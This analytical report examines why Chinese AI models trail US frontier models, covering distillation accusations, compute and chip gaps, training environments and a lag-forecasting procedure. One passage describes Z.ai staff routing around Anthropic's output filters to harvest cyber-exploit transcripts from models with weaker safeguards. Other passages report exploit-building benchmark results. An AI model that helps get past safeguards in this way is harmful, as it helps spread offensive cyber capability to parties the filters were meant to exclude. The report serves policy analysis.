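On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of relying on distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

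If distillation were the core, the heaviest users should have the best models. Anthropic's September counts allow a rough check.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 0.9 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 0.25 million |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 0.2 million |
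| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | 0.02 million |

Ranking the developers by volume of exchanges nearly reverses their ranking by model strength. Moonshot and Z.ai released the strongest open-weight models of the summer, and in July Lambert and Brand put both a tier above DeepSeek and Alibaba. Yet Alibaba's daily volume was about eight times Z.ai's. Similarly, in February MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, though its models were not the strongest from a Chinese developer.

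This comparison is crude because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detected, the periods differ, and followers also used other companies' models. According to the advisory, for example, Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. Past a certain amount, more data also may not help much. Still, the comparison suggests that copying does not explain most of the difference between one follower and another.

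### Skills the teacher doesn't show

Distillation might explain why the lag differs between domains, even if it doesn't explain differences between companies. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a student model trained on Claude's answers would be trained on a lot of programming and very little exploit building. In July, The Decoder suggested this as a reason that Kimi K3 was near the frontier on general tests but scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the best US models. Government testers had switched off the US models' filters, so they measured skills that someone distilling the models through the public service could hardly reach.

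This is a hypothesis, and nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3's training data contained. The best evidence for it concerns another company, Z.ai. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's staff tried to collect cyber outputs from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because Fable's filters spoiled the results. They then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. So filters do hinder copying, but one developer's filters protect a skill only until the copier finds a comparable model with weaker ones.

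Blocking a frontier model's outputs also doesn't always stop a follower from nearly matching it. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview. Z.ai couldn't have copied Mythos Preview through an ordinary account, because Anthropic never offered it to the general public, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil it.

#### Did Z.ai train for exploits?

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber skill "emergent". According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company did not train a dedicated security model, and the skill appeared as it expanded reinforcement learning to longer and more varied software tasks. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company deliberately included data and environments that rewarded finding vulnerabilities. By that account, only the gain in building exploits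 went beyond what Z.ai intended.

Anthropic's September findings make the word "emergent" harder to accept. According to Anthropic, Z.ai researchers turned public vulnerability data into capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model usually has to break into a practice target to recover hidden text. Z.ai then collected another American model's solutions and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. A model trained on such challenges practises exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding them.

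Together, the sources show that Z.ai trained for cyber skill on purpose. At most, Z.ai was surprised by how much exploit building improved, but that depends on its own account of its intentions. The details of the data collection come from a competitor's account.

Distillation alone probably wouldn't have been enough for GLM-5.3 to do as well as it did on ExploitBench. When Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the benchmark in October, GLM-5.3 took full control on 8 of 41 tasks and Opus 4.8 on one, so GLM-5.3 beat a newer version of one of its teachers. Models rarely surpass their teachers through imitation, but they can through reinforcement learning. However, the other American model, which Anthropic doesn't name, may have been a stronger teacher.

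K3 could then be weak at exploits simply because Moonshot didn't give it much practice, rather than because outputs were blocked. Anthropic has also found that distilling general reasoning can raise cyber and biological skill even when the copied exchanges barely mention those subjects. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, since a model trained on Claude's outputs should then have gained some exploit skill despite the filters, though perhaps much less than from direct examples.

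#### Where filters can't be the reason

Frontier developers sell help with long coding jobs, hard mathematics and image questions to anyone who pays. Followers have still lagged by six to eight months on long tasks, more than seven on research-level mathematics and about seven on the furniture test. Blocked outputs could slow copying and so explain an extra lag in cyber and perhaps biology, but not the rest of the pattern.

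A lab could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of one base model on the same teacher's general outputs, adding exploit transcripts for only one of them, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. Using an open-weight teacher such as GLM-5.3 would avoid the legal problem of copying a closed model. If the two copies ended up equally good at exploits, filters would matter little to a follower with its own training environments.

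### How much the followers' own training matters

Lambert thinks distillation matters less with each generation. A few years ago, a developer that trained on a million transcripts of a frontier agent could get very close to the frontier. Now the transcripts mainly give the model a starting point in a domain, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Writing about GLM-5.3 on Interconnects, Lambert argues that nobody can distil the practice environments, the software for running them at scale or the methods for combining them. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute.

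Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes frontier models more useful to copiers because the models can grade the student's attempts. Lambert objects that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that grading them through a commercial service would be slow and extremely expensive. At an illustrative 50 cents each, 30 million attempts would cost $15 million, about a seventh of Z.ai's revenue in 2025.

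That is a lot of money for a follower, but not impossible, and fraudulent accounts don't always pay full price. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February were far too few to grade a run of that size. Its 12.1 million in two weeks of July come much closer, although Anthropic says DeepSeek used that traffic to collect reasoning and doesn't mention grading. Cost is therefore a weaker objection than it was in the spring. Brand's objection about speed is stronger, since a developer wants the grader running beside the model it is training, and its own smaller grader may work just as well.

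Training on a stronger model's outputs also may not produce a better student. Lambert reports that many researchers have tried and failed to improve on a leading open collection of reasoning examples by using a better teacher. The collection came from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that is old by the field's standards. Lambert doesn't know whether training an open model such as Olmo on Claude's full reasoning would make the open model smarter. Better teachers may have failed to help because a student learns best from text similar to what it saw in earlier training, but nobody has confirmed this.

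The sceptics' most persuasive point is that anybody can copy an open-weight follower. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights can get everything that closed developers hide, including the model's reasoning and output probabilities. If distillation were enough, any company with moderate resources could quickly reach K3's level, and Brand says this hasn't happened. In December, Amazon's Ergo was still nearly three months further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's best model. This doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because licences and reluctance to build on Chinese models may have held some American companies back.

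Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who also doesn't think that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation". OpenAI has a reason to emphasise copying, since it has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models.

There are few direct measurements of how much distillation helps. Anthropic reports that distillation gave a significant gain in coding, reasoning and agentic work in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it doesn't quantify the gain. Brand expects no follower to publish the obvious test, which is to train one copy of a model on a frontier model's outputs and another on an older open model's, because the paper would reveal how the developer got the data.

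Lambert estimates that distillation gains a follower a few months in a particular domain, which is closer to the accusers' position than the tone of the argument suggests. Without those months, a measured lag of four to eight months would grow by half or more. Followers would still be well under two years behind, and the remaining differences between domains would need another explanation.

Kratsios predicted in April that companies relying on distillation would lose ground as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The prediction has had one early test. Anthropic strengthened its detection with Fable 5 and made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to recover with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Sixty-four days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index.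 The lag had not grown, although part of K3.1 Pro's score may come from benchmark recall, and Moonshot could have collected its data earlier or from another developer's models.

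## Explaining the lag: computing power, research and training data

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Distillation may make up for part of this gap. The remaining gap may matter more in some domains than in others, because skills differ in how much computing power, research and practice material they take to train.

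### How big the compute gap is

Analysts count chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the US-to-China ratio a little higher, at nine to one, but estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, presumably one larger than MiniMax or Zhipu.

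Spending plans show a similar gap. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

China is much closer to the US in buildings and electricity than in chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China against 56 in the US, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000.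 Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity.

### Chinese, smuggled and rented chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls have slowed China substantially, even though officials often took months to close loopholes. The US has since allowed some sales of the H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved the production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

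China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, does about half the arithmetic of an H100. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

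The bottleneck in Huawei's chip production is *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Those chips amount to less than half a percent of the compute Nvidia will ship this year, so smuggling can't close the national gap. But they are roughly equivalent to all of Horinger, which would be a great deal for one developer.

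Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. That is about 5,000 H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules put no cap on remote use, even of Nvidia's newest chips, and that cloud providers don't publish the total, so nobody outside those companies knows it. Estimates that assign chips to the country where they are located will therefore understate what Chinese developers can use.

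This route may be closing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes moves by Washington and the American developers in November against smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, has argued for this kind of tightening, saying America's main task is to avoid squandering its existing advantage.

### Where the compute goes

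AI developers use compute for experiments, pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Epoch AI finds that most of it goes to experiments, which are trial runs that show which ideas work before a developer commits to a large run. This was also true of MiniMax and Zhipu, so they still had to run experiments even though they could copy the leaders.

Running a model for users is the easiest use of computing power for an open-weight developer to hand to others, because any cloud company can run the model once its weights are public. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread this way. A closed developer has to find all the chips for its customers itself.

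Reinforcement learning takes more compute as tasks get longer. Suppose one attempt at a mathematics problem takes 20,000 tokens and one attempt at a coding job takes a million, about as many as DeepSeek V4 Flash read per bug fix when Chen and colleagues tested it. A billion tokens is then enough for 50,000 mathematics attempts or 1,000 coding attempts. If the model solves 30% of the problems and completes 5% of the jobs, it has 15,000 successes to learn from in mathematics and 50 in coding. These numbers are illustrative, and they exaggerate the difference in compute, because a chip can reuse most of its work on text the model has already read. But a developer with a tenth of the compute would still run short on long tasks well before short ones.

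Huawei's memory problem may make this worse. A chip has to go through the model's parameters again for each batch of tokens it writes, so writing depends on memory speed more than reading does. Half of the chips Huawei will make this year are a version designed for reading prompts, with slower memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of writing, so these chips are probably less useful for it than their arithmetic speed suggests.

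### Which links to domains anyone has measured

| Kind of skill | What it seems to need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow skills that a program can check | little pre-training, many cheap attempts | measured on small distilled models; one estimate for a large model |
| Broad knowledge | a large model and a lot of pre-training | measured on small models; inferred for flagships |
| Long agentic tasks | many long attempts | inferred from the cost of an attempt |
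| Judgement in expert work | tasks and grading by experts | inferred |

DeepSeek's R1 is the best case for the top row. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek was still only one to four months behind. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little computing power for post-training.

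Evidence indicates that small models lose the most on broad knowledge tasks that require recalling facts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on these tasks. Flagship followers such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are large enough for them, so if Moonshot lacks anything here, it is more likely the compute to train so many parameters well.

The link between compute and lag on long agentic tasks is an inference, though it fits the measured lags, which are longer on tasks of an hour or more than on short coding tasks. Epoch AI lacks good data even on developers' total compute budgets, so nobody can compare the compute a follower used on long attempts with its lag.

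### What Z.ai gained without a new base model

GLM-5.3 is the most useful case for separating the effect of pre-training from what comes after, because Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and announced the new version less than eight weeks later. The model card reports scores for both versions. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of success rose, to account for differences in difficulty between the tests.

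| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (hard command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 times |
| SWE-Marathon (large software jobs) | 19.4% | 42.5% | 3.1 times |
| DeepSWE (long programming jobs) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 times |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 59.9% | 73.0% | 1.8 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (easier command-line tasks) | 81.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 times |
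| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 times |

Performance improved most on long software tasks and least on the broad exam. This is expected if knowledge comes mainly from pre-training and skill at long tasks comes mainly from practice afterwards. However, the exam is weak evidence that knowledge comes mainly from pre-training, because the model could use tools and may have looked things up.

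Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, on public benchmarks. But the Toolathlon score comes from that test's official evaluation service, and Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 1508 to 1769 on GDPval-AA, its rating of professional work. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large gain in exploit building. So the improvement is real, even if some of the figures overstate it.

Model size made surprisingly little difference on long coding jobs. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3, but scored 66.9% on DeepSWE against K3's 67.5%. Interconnects calls K3's developer, Moonshot, strong in pre-training and GLM's developer, Z.ai, strong in post-training, and these different strengths led to similar results.

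The jump was quick and needed no new pre-training run, but Z.ai attributes it partly to more compute and hasn't published how much. It also started from a suitable base model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model that began the series in February, describes a pre-training corpus of 27 trillion tokens that gave priority to code and reasoning early on. The same eight weeks of practice might have done much less for a skill that the base model barely had.

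A follower's lag on long coding or security tasks can shrink within two months of its last release without a new base model, so forecasters can't rely on a new base model as an early sign.

### Practice environments and expert data

Z.ai could run that much reinforcement learning only because it had enough *training environments*. A training environment is a practice task packaged with the software the model works in and a way of scoring the result. More chips don't produce more environments by themselves, so the supply of environments is a separate limit on reinforcement learning.

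Developers can build bug-fixing tasks by the thousand from public code. Tasks that an expert must set and grade take longer to build. According to a launch post quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai moved its training environments for GLM-5.3 toward tasks that resemble "real units of expert work". The model's gain on GDPval-AA, where it rated above Claude Fable 5 (1743) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1730), suggests that this worked.

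Followers can buy training data instead of building it all themselves. Interconnects reports that the market for reinforcement learning data in China is growing quickly, largely because American data companies are selling to Chinese developers. A Chinese company might buy the same training environments as an American one and release the resulting model sooner. Much of this account comes from rumour, and Interconnects says its estimate of the market's size is very uncertain.

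If this explanation is right, a lead based on data should be shorter than one based on chips, because a vendor can sell the same training environment to many developers, but two developers can't use the same chip at once. Followers would then stay behind in domains where no vendor sells good environments, or where the leader builds its own and doesn't share them. Wet-lab biology could be one such domain, though nobody has measured the lag there.

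According to Interconnects, many companies around the world choose which data to buy by looking at which benchmarks they are behind on. This would close the lag fastest on the skills that benchmarks measure, and it is one more reason to expect a longer lag on work that no popular benchmark covers.

Some of the lag in visual reasoning among open-weight models may come from developers choosing to leave out image processing. The flagship GLM models, for example, can't process images, which lets Z.ai concentrate on text and code.

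### How research ideas spread

Developers with less computing power might also narrow the gap by having better ideas. A shortage of chips gives them some reason to look for more efficient methods, and because their training runs are smaller, they lose less when a risky one fails. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with two influential methods: MLA, which reduces the memory a model uses while generating text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

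Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some ideas, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, help more in larger training runs. Money also attracts talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch AI therefore expects labs with more compute to innovate faster, if anything.

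Copying is quicker than inventing, partly because a successful product shows that something is possible. Developers couldn't be sure that long chains of reasoning were worth a large budget until o1 appeared, and several tried the approach within months. Ideas also spread through papers, conversations and people changing jobs. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

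Epoch AI gives two limits on how much followers gain from the spread of research. First, leaders gain from it too. They can read DeepSeek's papers and take apart any open-weight model, and they hire researchers from smaller rivals as well as losing researchers to them. Second, followers need time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it would have to start a training run, which might take three months, while the frontier kept moving.

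The three months apply to a training run from scratch. A post-training method can be applied to an existing base model, as with GLM-5.3, so it should spread faster than one that requires a new base model. This partly explains why reasoning spread quickly. Outsiders also learn more from some releases than from others. Anyone can see that a frontier model now completes day-long jobs, but they can infer little from that about which training environments taught it to do so.

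### Why the lag is months and not years

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should lag by more than four to eight months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If developers' compute budgets grow at that rate, the follower has as much compute as the leader had 3.3 doublings, or 30 months, ago. With a 3.5-fold gap in compute, the lag would be 16 months.

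Part of the answer is that the national ratio is a poor guide to any one model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. All three divide their chips among several uses. RAND finds that export controls can hurt a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A country that is short of chips can usually gather enough for one good model, but it runs fewer experiments and competing projects and serves fewer customers.

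Borrowing from the leaders accounts for more. If distillation cuts what a follower needs to a fifth, which is within Epoch AI's rough range, a tenfold gap shrinks to twofold. That is one doubling, or nine months, which is close to the longest lags testers have measured. The match could easily be luck, because the fivefold figure is a guess and leaves out the ideas that followers copy without distillation.

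Release dates also hide some of the gap. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model days after finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and this is likely the biggest reason Chinese developers appear to keep up. Z.ai then withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing, so "days" may be too short for the open-weight version. Even so, if the leaders typically hold models two or three months longer, a public lag of four to eight months means a true lag of six to eleven.

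These explanations fit the differences between domains better than a shortage of chips alone does. Followers are close where a published recipe, attempts that use few resources, and bought or borrowed data can make up for having less compute. They are further behind on research mathematics and long attacks, where attempts use more resources or practice material is scarce. The evidence doesn't let us separate how much each factor contributes, because a domain that is short of one is often short of the others.

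### Whether the gap will widen

Several people close to the subject expect followers to fall further behind. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months, and Parekh describes a lead growing from between three and six months to nine. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, already puts the lead at six to nine months.

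Chip supply is the strongest support for the prediction. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable fast memory in 2028 as all of China makes, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers may find ways around this. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim holds up, domestic chips can already support a large training run, but developers also need computing power for the experiments that come before it.

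The other argument is that frontier models increasingly do their developers' research, so more compute means more researchers as well as more chips for them to use. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research about 1.9 times as fast if the models were equally capable. The gain is smaller than the advantage because research is hard to split into parallel tasks. The estimate implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a tenfold advantage would make research about 3.2 times as fast.

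A leader moving 1.9 times as fast as a rival that had to work everything out for itself would gain nearly six months on it every year. Lags haven't grown nearly that fast, which suggests followers still get much of their progress from the leaders. For the gap to widen, the leaders' research has to advance faster than copying as well as the followers' own work. In April, Epoch AI judged the speed-up from AI research to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Since then, Claude Fable 5.2 has raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 169 to 174 in about two months, when the trend would have added only two or three points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart caution that this is one data point.

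The gap in scores might widen without the lag getting longer. If followers always need six months to work out what to copy and train on it, and the frontier starts moving twice as fast, they will be twice as many points behind but still six months late.

Some things could narrow the lag. Followers can use AI in their own research, and the strongest open-weight models are free to them. Interconnects suggests that if models come to improve through feedback from users, developers that release quickly will get that feedback sooner. China could also pool its chips, as it does in AI Futures Project's scenario, and give one developer as much compute as a leading American company has. The November restrictions are too recent to have had much effect either way. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so it had finished training the model before most of the restrictions could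 affect it.

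## Predicting how soon a new capability will be copied

A forecaster can estimate how long followers will take to copy a new frontier capability from how long they took in similar domains. The estimate then needs adjusting for features that made copying faster or slower in the past.

### A forecasting procedure

1. Name the test and the score that will count as a match.
2. Start from the lag in the nearest domain that somebody has measured.
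3. Answer the five questions below. Move the estimate by half a month for each answer that differs from that domain's.
4. Add about two months, because the measured lags look backwards.
5. Put a range around the result.

| Question | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program check success? | yes, and practice tasks are plentiful | no, it takes an expert or an experiment |
| Can followers query a model that shows the skill? | yes, anyone can pay for its outputs | no, the developer filters or restricts them |
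| How much compute does the skill need? | little, because attempts are short | a lot, because attempts are long or the model is larger |
| Do public tests and paying customers reward it? | both do | neither does |
| Where does it fall in its era? | late | at the start |

An answer between the two columns leaves the estimate unchanged.

A forecast needs a specific test of whether a capability has been copied. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in building exploits for them. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, but that its gain in finding flaws was unclear. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and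 raised four false alarms. A forecast of when other models would match its "hacking skill" could therefore have come true before the announcement or still be open, depending on whether it meant finding flaws or building exploits.

If no measured domain is similar to the new capability, the general average is the best starting point. Epoch AI's strict average of six months is safer, because a follower that is slightly behind has not yet matched the leader.

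The question about rewards is the easiest to answer from outside, because followers publish results on the tests they care about. scaling01 notes that Moonshot's 35 published results for Kimi K3 included no cyber, biology or chemistry benchmarks, and the model was weak at exploits. Paying customers push followers toward everyday work instead. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

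The two-month correction in the fourth step comes from Epoch AI's scores for four frontier models that followers have since matched. On average, followers took 54 days longer to match a model than the lag on the day it came out. The correction is rough, because the four results ranged from 22 days shorter to 166 days longer.

### Three eras

The last question in the table comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras. In the early scaling era (2022 to 2024), developers mainly built larger models. The reasoning era (2024 to 2025) began with o1-preview. In the agentic era since then, models use tools over many steps. In their account, a frontier developer jumps ahead at the start of each era, and others then work out what it did and close the gap.

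They chose four benchmarks for each era and averaged the scores, setting the era's best result at 100.

| Era | Closed model to match | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | nearly 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

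The first figure is measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. The time roughly halves from one era to the next only if the agentic era began with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 over GPT-5.2 as the starting point because experts found it more reliable in use.

The composite scores are also a weaker measure of the size of the gaps than they seem. The first open challenger trailed by 35.8 points in the early scaling era and by 12.1 in the reasoning era, but these numbers aren't comparable because the tests changed and the scale was reset. A gap also counts as closed once an open model passes the era's first closed model, even if it still trails the best one. R1-0528 closed the reasoning-era gap with a score of 78, but OpenAI and Google had already released o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by then.

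Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays between training and release are not new. They are responding to the possible objection that American developers now spend longer on safety testing, which would make followers look quicker than they are. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, compared with an estimated 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5.

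SemiAnalysis sells investors a financial model of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its customers have a financial stake in how long closed models stay ahead. That is a reason to check its account against other data, and Epoch AI's scores only partly support it. Followers took 130 days to match o1-mini, released at the very start of the reasoning era, but 286 days to match o3, released seven months later. Early copying was quick because the method behind o1 was cheap and easy to guess. The start of an era probably slows followers only when outsiders can't tell how the leader did it, so the era question deserves no more weight than the other four.

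### Checking the procedure against measured domains

In the table below, every domain starts from the general average of six months, because starting from its own measured lag would make the test circular. Only the answers to the five questions change that starting figure. The table omits the two-month correction because the measured lags are also retrospective.

| Domain | Answers that shorten | Answers that lengthen | Estimate | Measured lag | Result |
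|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bug fixes | 5 | 0 | 3.5 months | 1 to 5 months | hit |
| Competition mathematics | 4 | 0 | 4 months | 3 to 8 months | hit |
| Short security tasks | 3 | 0 | 4.5 months | 4 to 5 months | hit |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 3 | 0 | 4.5 months | 5 to 6 months | miss, too short |
| Long agentic tasks | 2 | 2 | 6 months | 6 to 8 months | hit |
| Building exploits and long attacks | 1 | 2 | 6.5 months | 4 to 7 months | hit |
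| Furniture photos | 1 | 1 | 6 months | about 7 months | miss, too short |
| Research mathematics with known answers | 2 | 2 | 6 months | more than 7 months | miss, too short |

Five hits out of eight is a weak result, because guessing six months every time would have scored four, and the measured ranges are wide enough to make some hits easy. The half-month step also fits these domains better than a full-month step, which would have scored only three, so the table isn't an independent test of the half-month step.

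The three estimates that missed were all too short. In two of those domains, neither public tests nor customers give followers much reason to improve. That lack of incentive should probably add more than half a month to an estimate, though two cases are too few to tell how much more.

One of the correct predictions may not hold. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects. Fable 5 was less than three months old when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If other tests show similar results, the lag on long software jobs is already well under six months.

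The procedure can't date a match on safeguards, because months are a poor measure there.

### Did anyone match Mythos Preview?

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind the US in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. He was describing the lag at the time, but if the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, China would match that model's cyber capabilities between 7 October 2026 and 7 April 2027.

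Axios contrasted Amodei's remark with Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released ten weeks later that rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the skill Amodei was talking about. When CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution.

GLM-5.3 is a better test. Z.ai announced it on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview, and released the weights two weeks later. Whether it matches Mythos Preview depends on the evaluator.

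| Evaluator | What it found | Match with Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Fasano and colleagues) | working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% | yes |
| CAISI, as AsiaOne reports | about four months behind leading US systems | probably |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | level with the frontier of six to seven months earlier | no |
| Irregular (Pogorelec) | 3 of 13 attack scenarios completed at least once | probably not |
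| Japan's AI Safety Institute (日本時事新聞) | full control on 8 of 41 ExploitBench tasks | no; the strongest US models averaged 20 in a separate test |
| Z.ai (eWeek) | 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 | probably not |

CAISI's figure is ambiguous because two leading models came out in April. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the earlier trend and Mythos Preview seven months ahead, so a follower could match GPT-5.5 and still be well behind Mythos Preview.

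Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 3 of 13 scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Even if every run on those three scenarios succeeded, the model completed at most 23% of its runs. Epoch AI lists completion rates on the same test of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 was therefore below Mythos Preview, provided Irregular used the same scenarios for both, but it may have been above Opus 4.8.

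GLM-5.3 looks like a partial match for Mythos Preview. It is close at producing some kind of working attack but weaker at taking full control and finishing long operations. By Anthropic's own measure, the range its chief executive forecast was one to two months too long. On the stricter measures, the forecast is still unresolved because Mythos Preview was only eight months old in early December. Running the same tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro's public weights may settle the question.

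The five-question procedure does no better. The nearest domain is AISI's simulated network attack, where followers were about seven months behind. The procedure adds half a month because hardly anyone outside Anthropic's partners could query Mythos Preview, and two more months because the forecast looks forward. The resulting forecast of 9.5 months, or late January 2027, is about five months too long if Anthropic's researchers are right.

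### Forecasts of general capability

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line that showed open models catching up with the frontier on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open model was still 93 days behind on that date. Amazon's Ergo, the new release nearest that day, came out two days earlier and was 175 days behind at launch.

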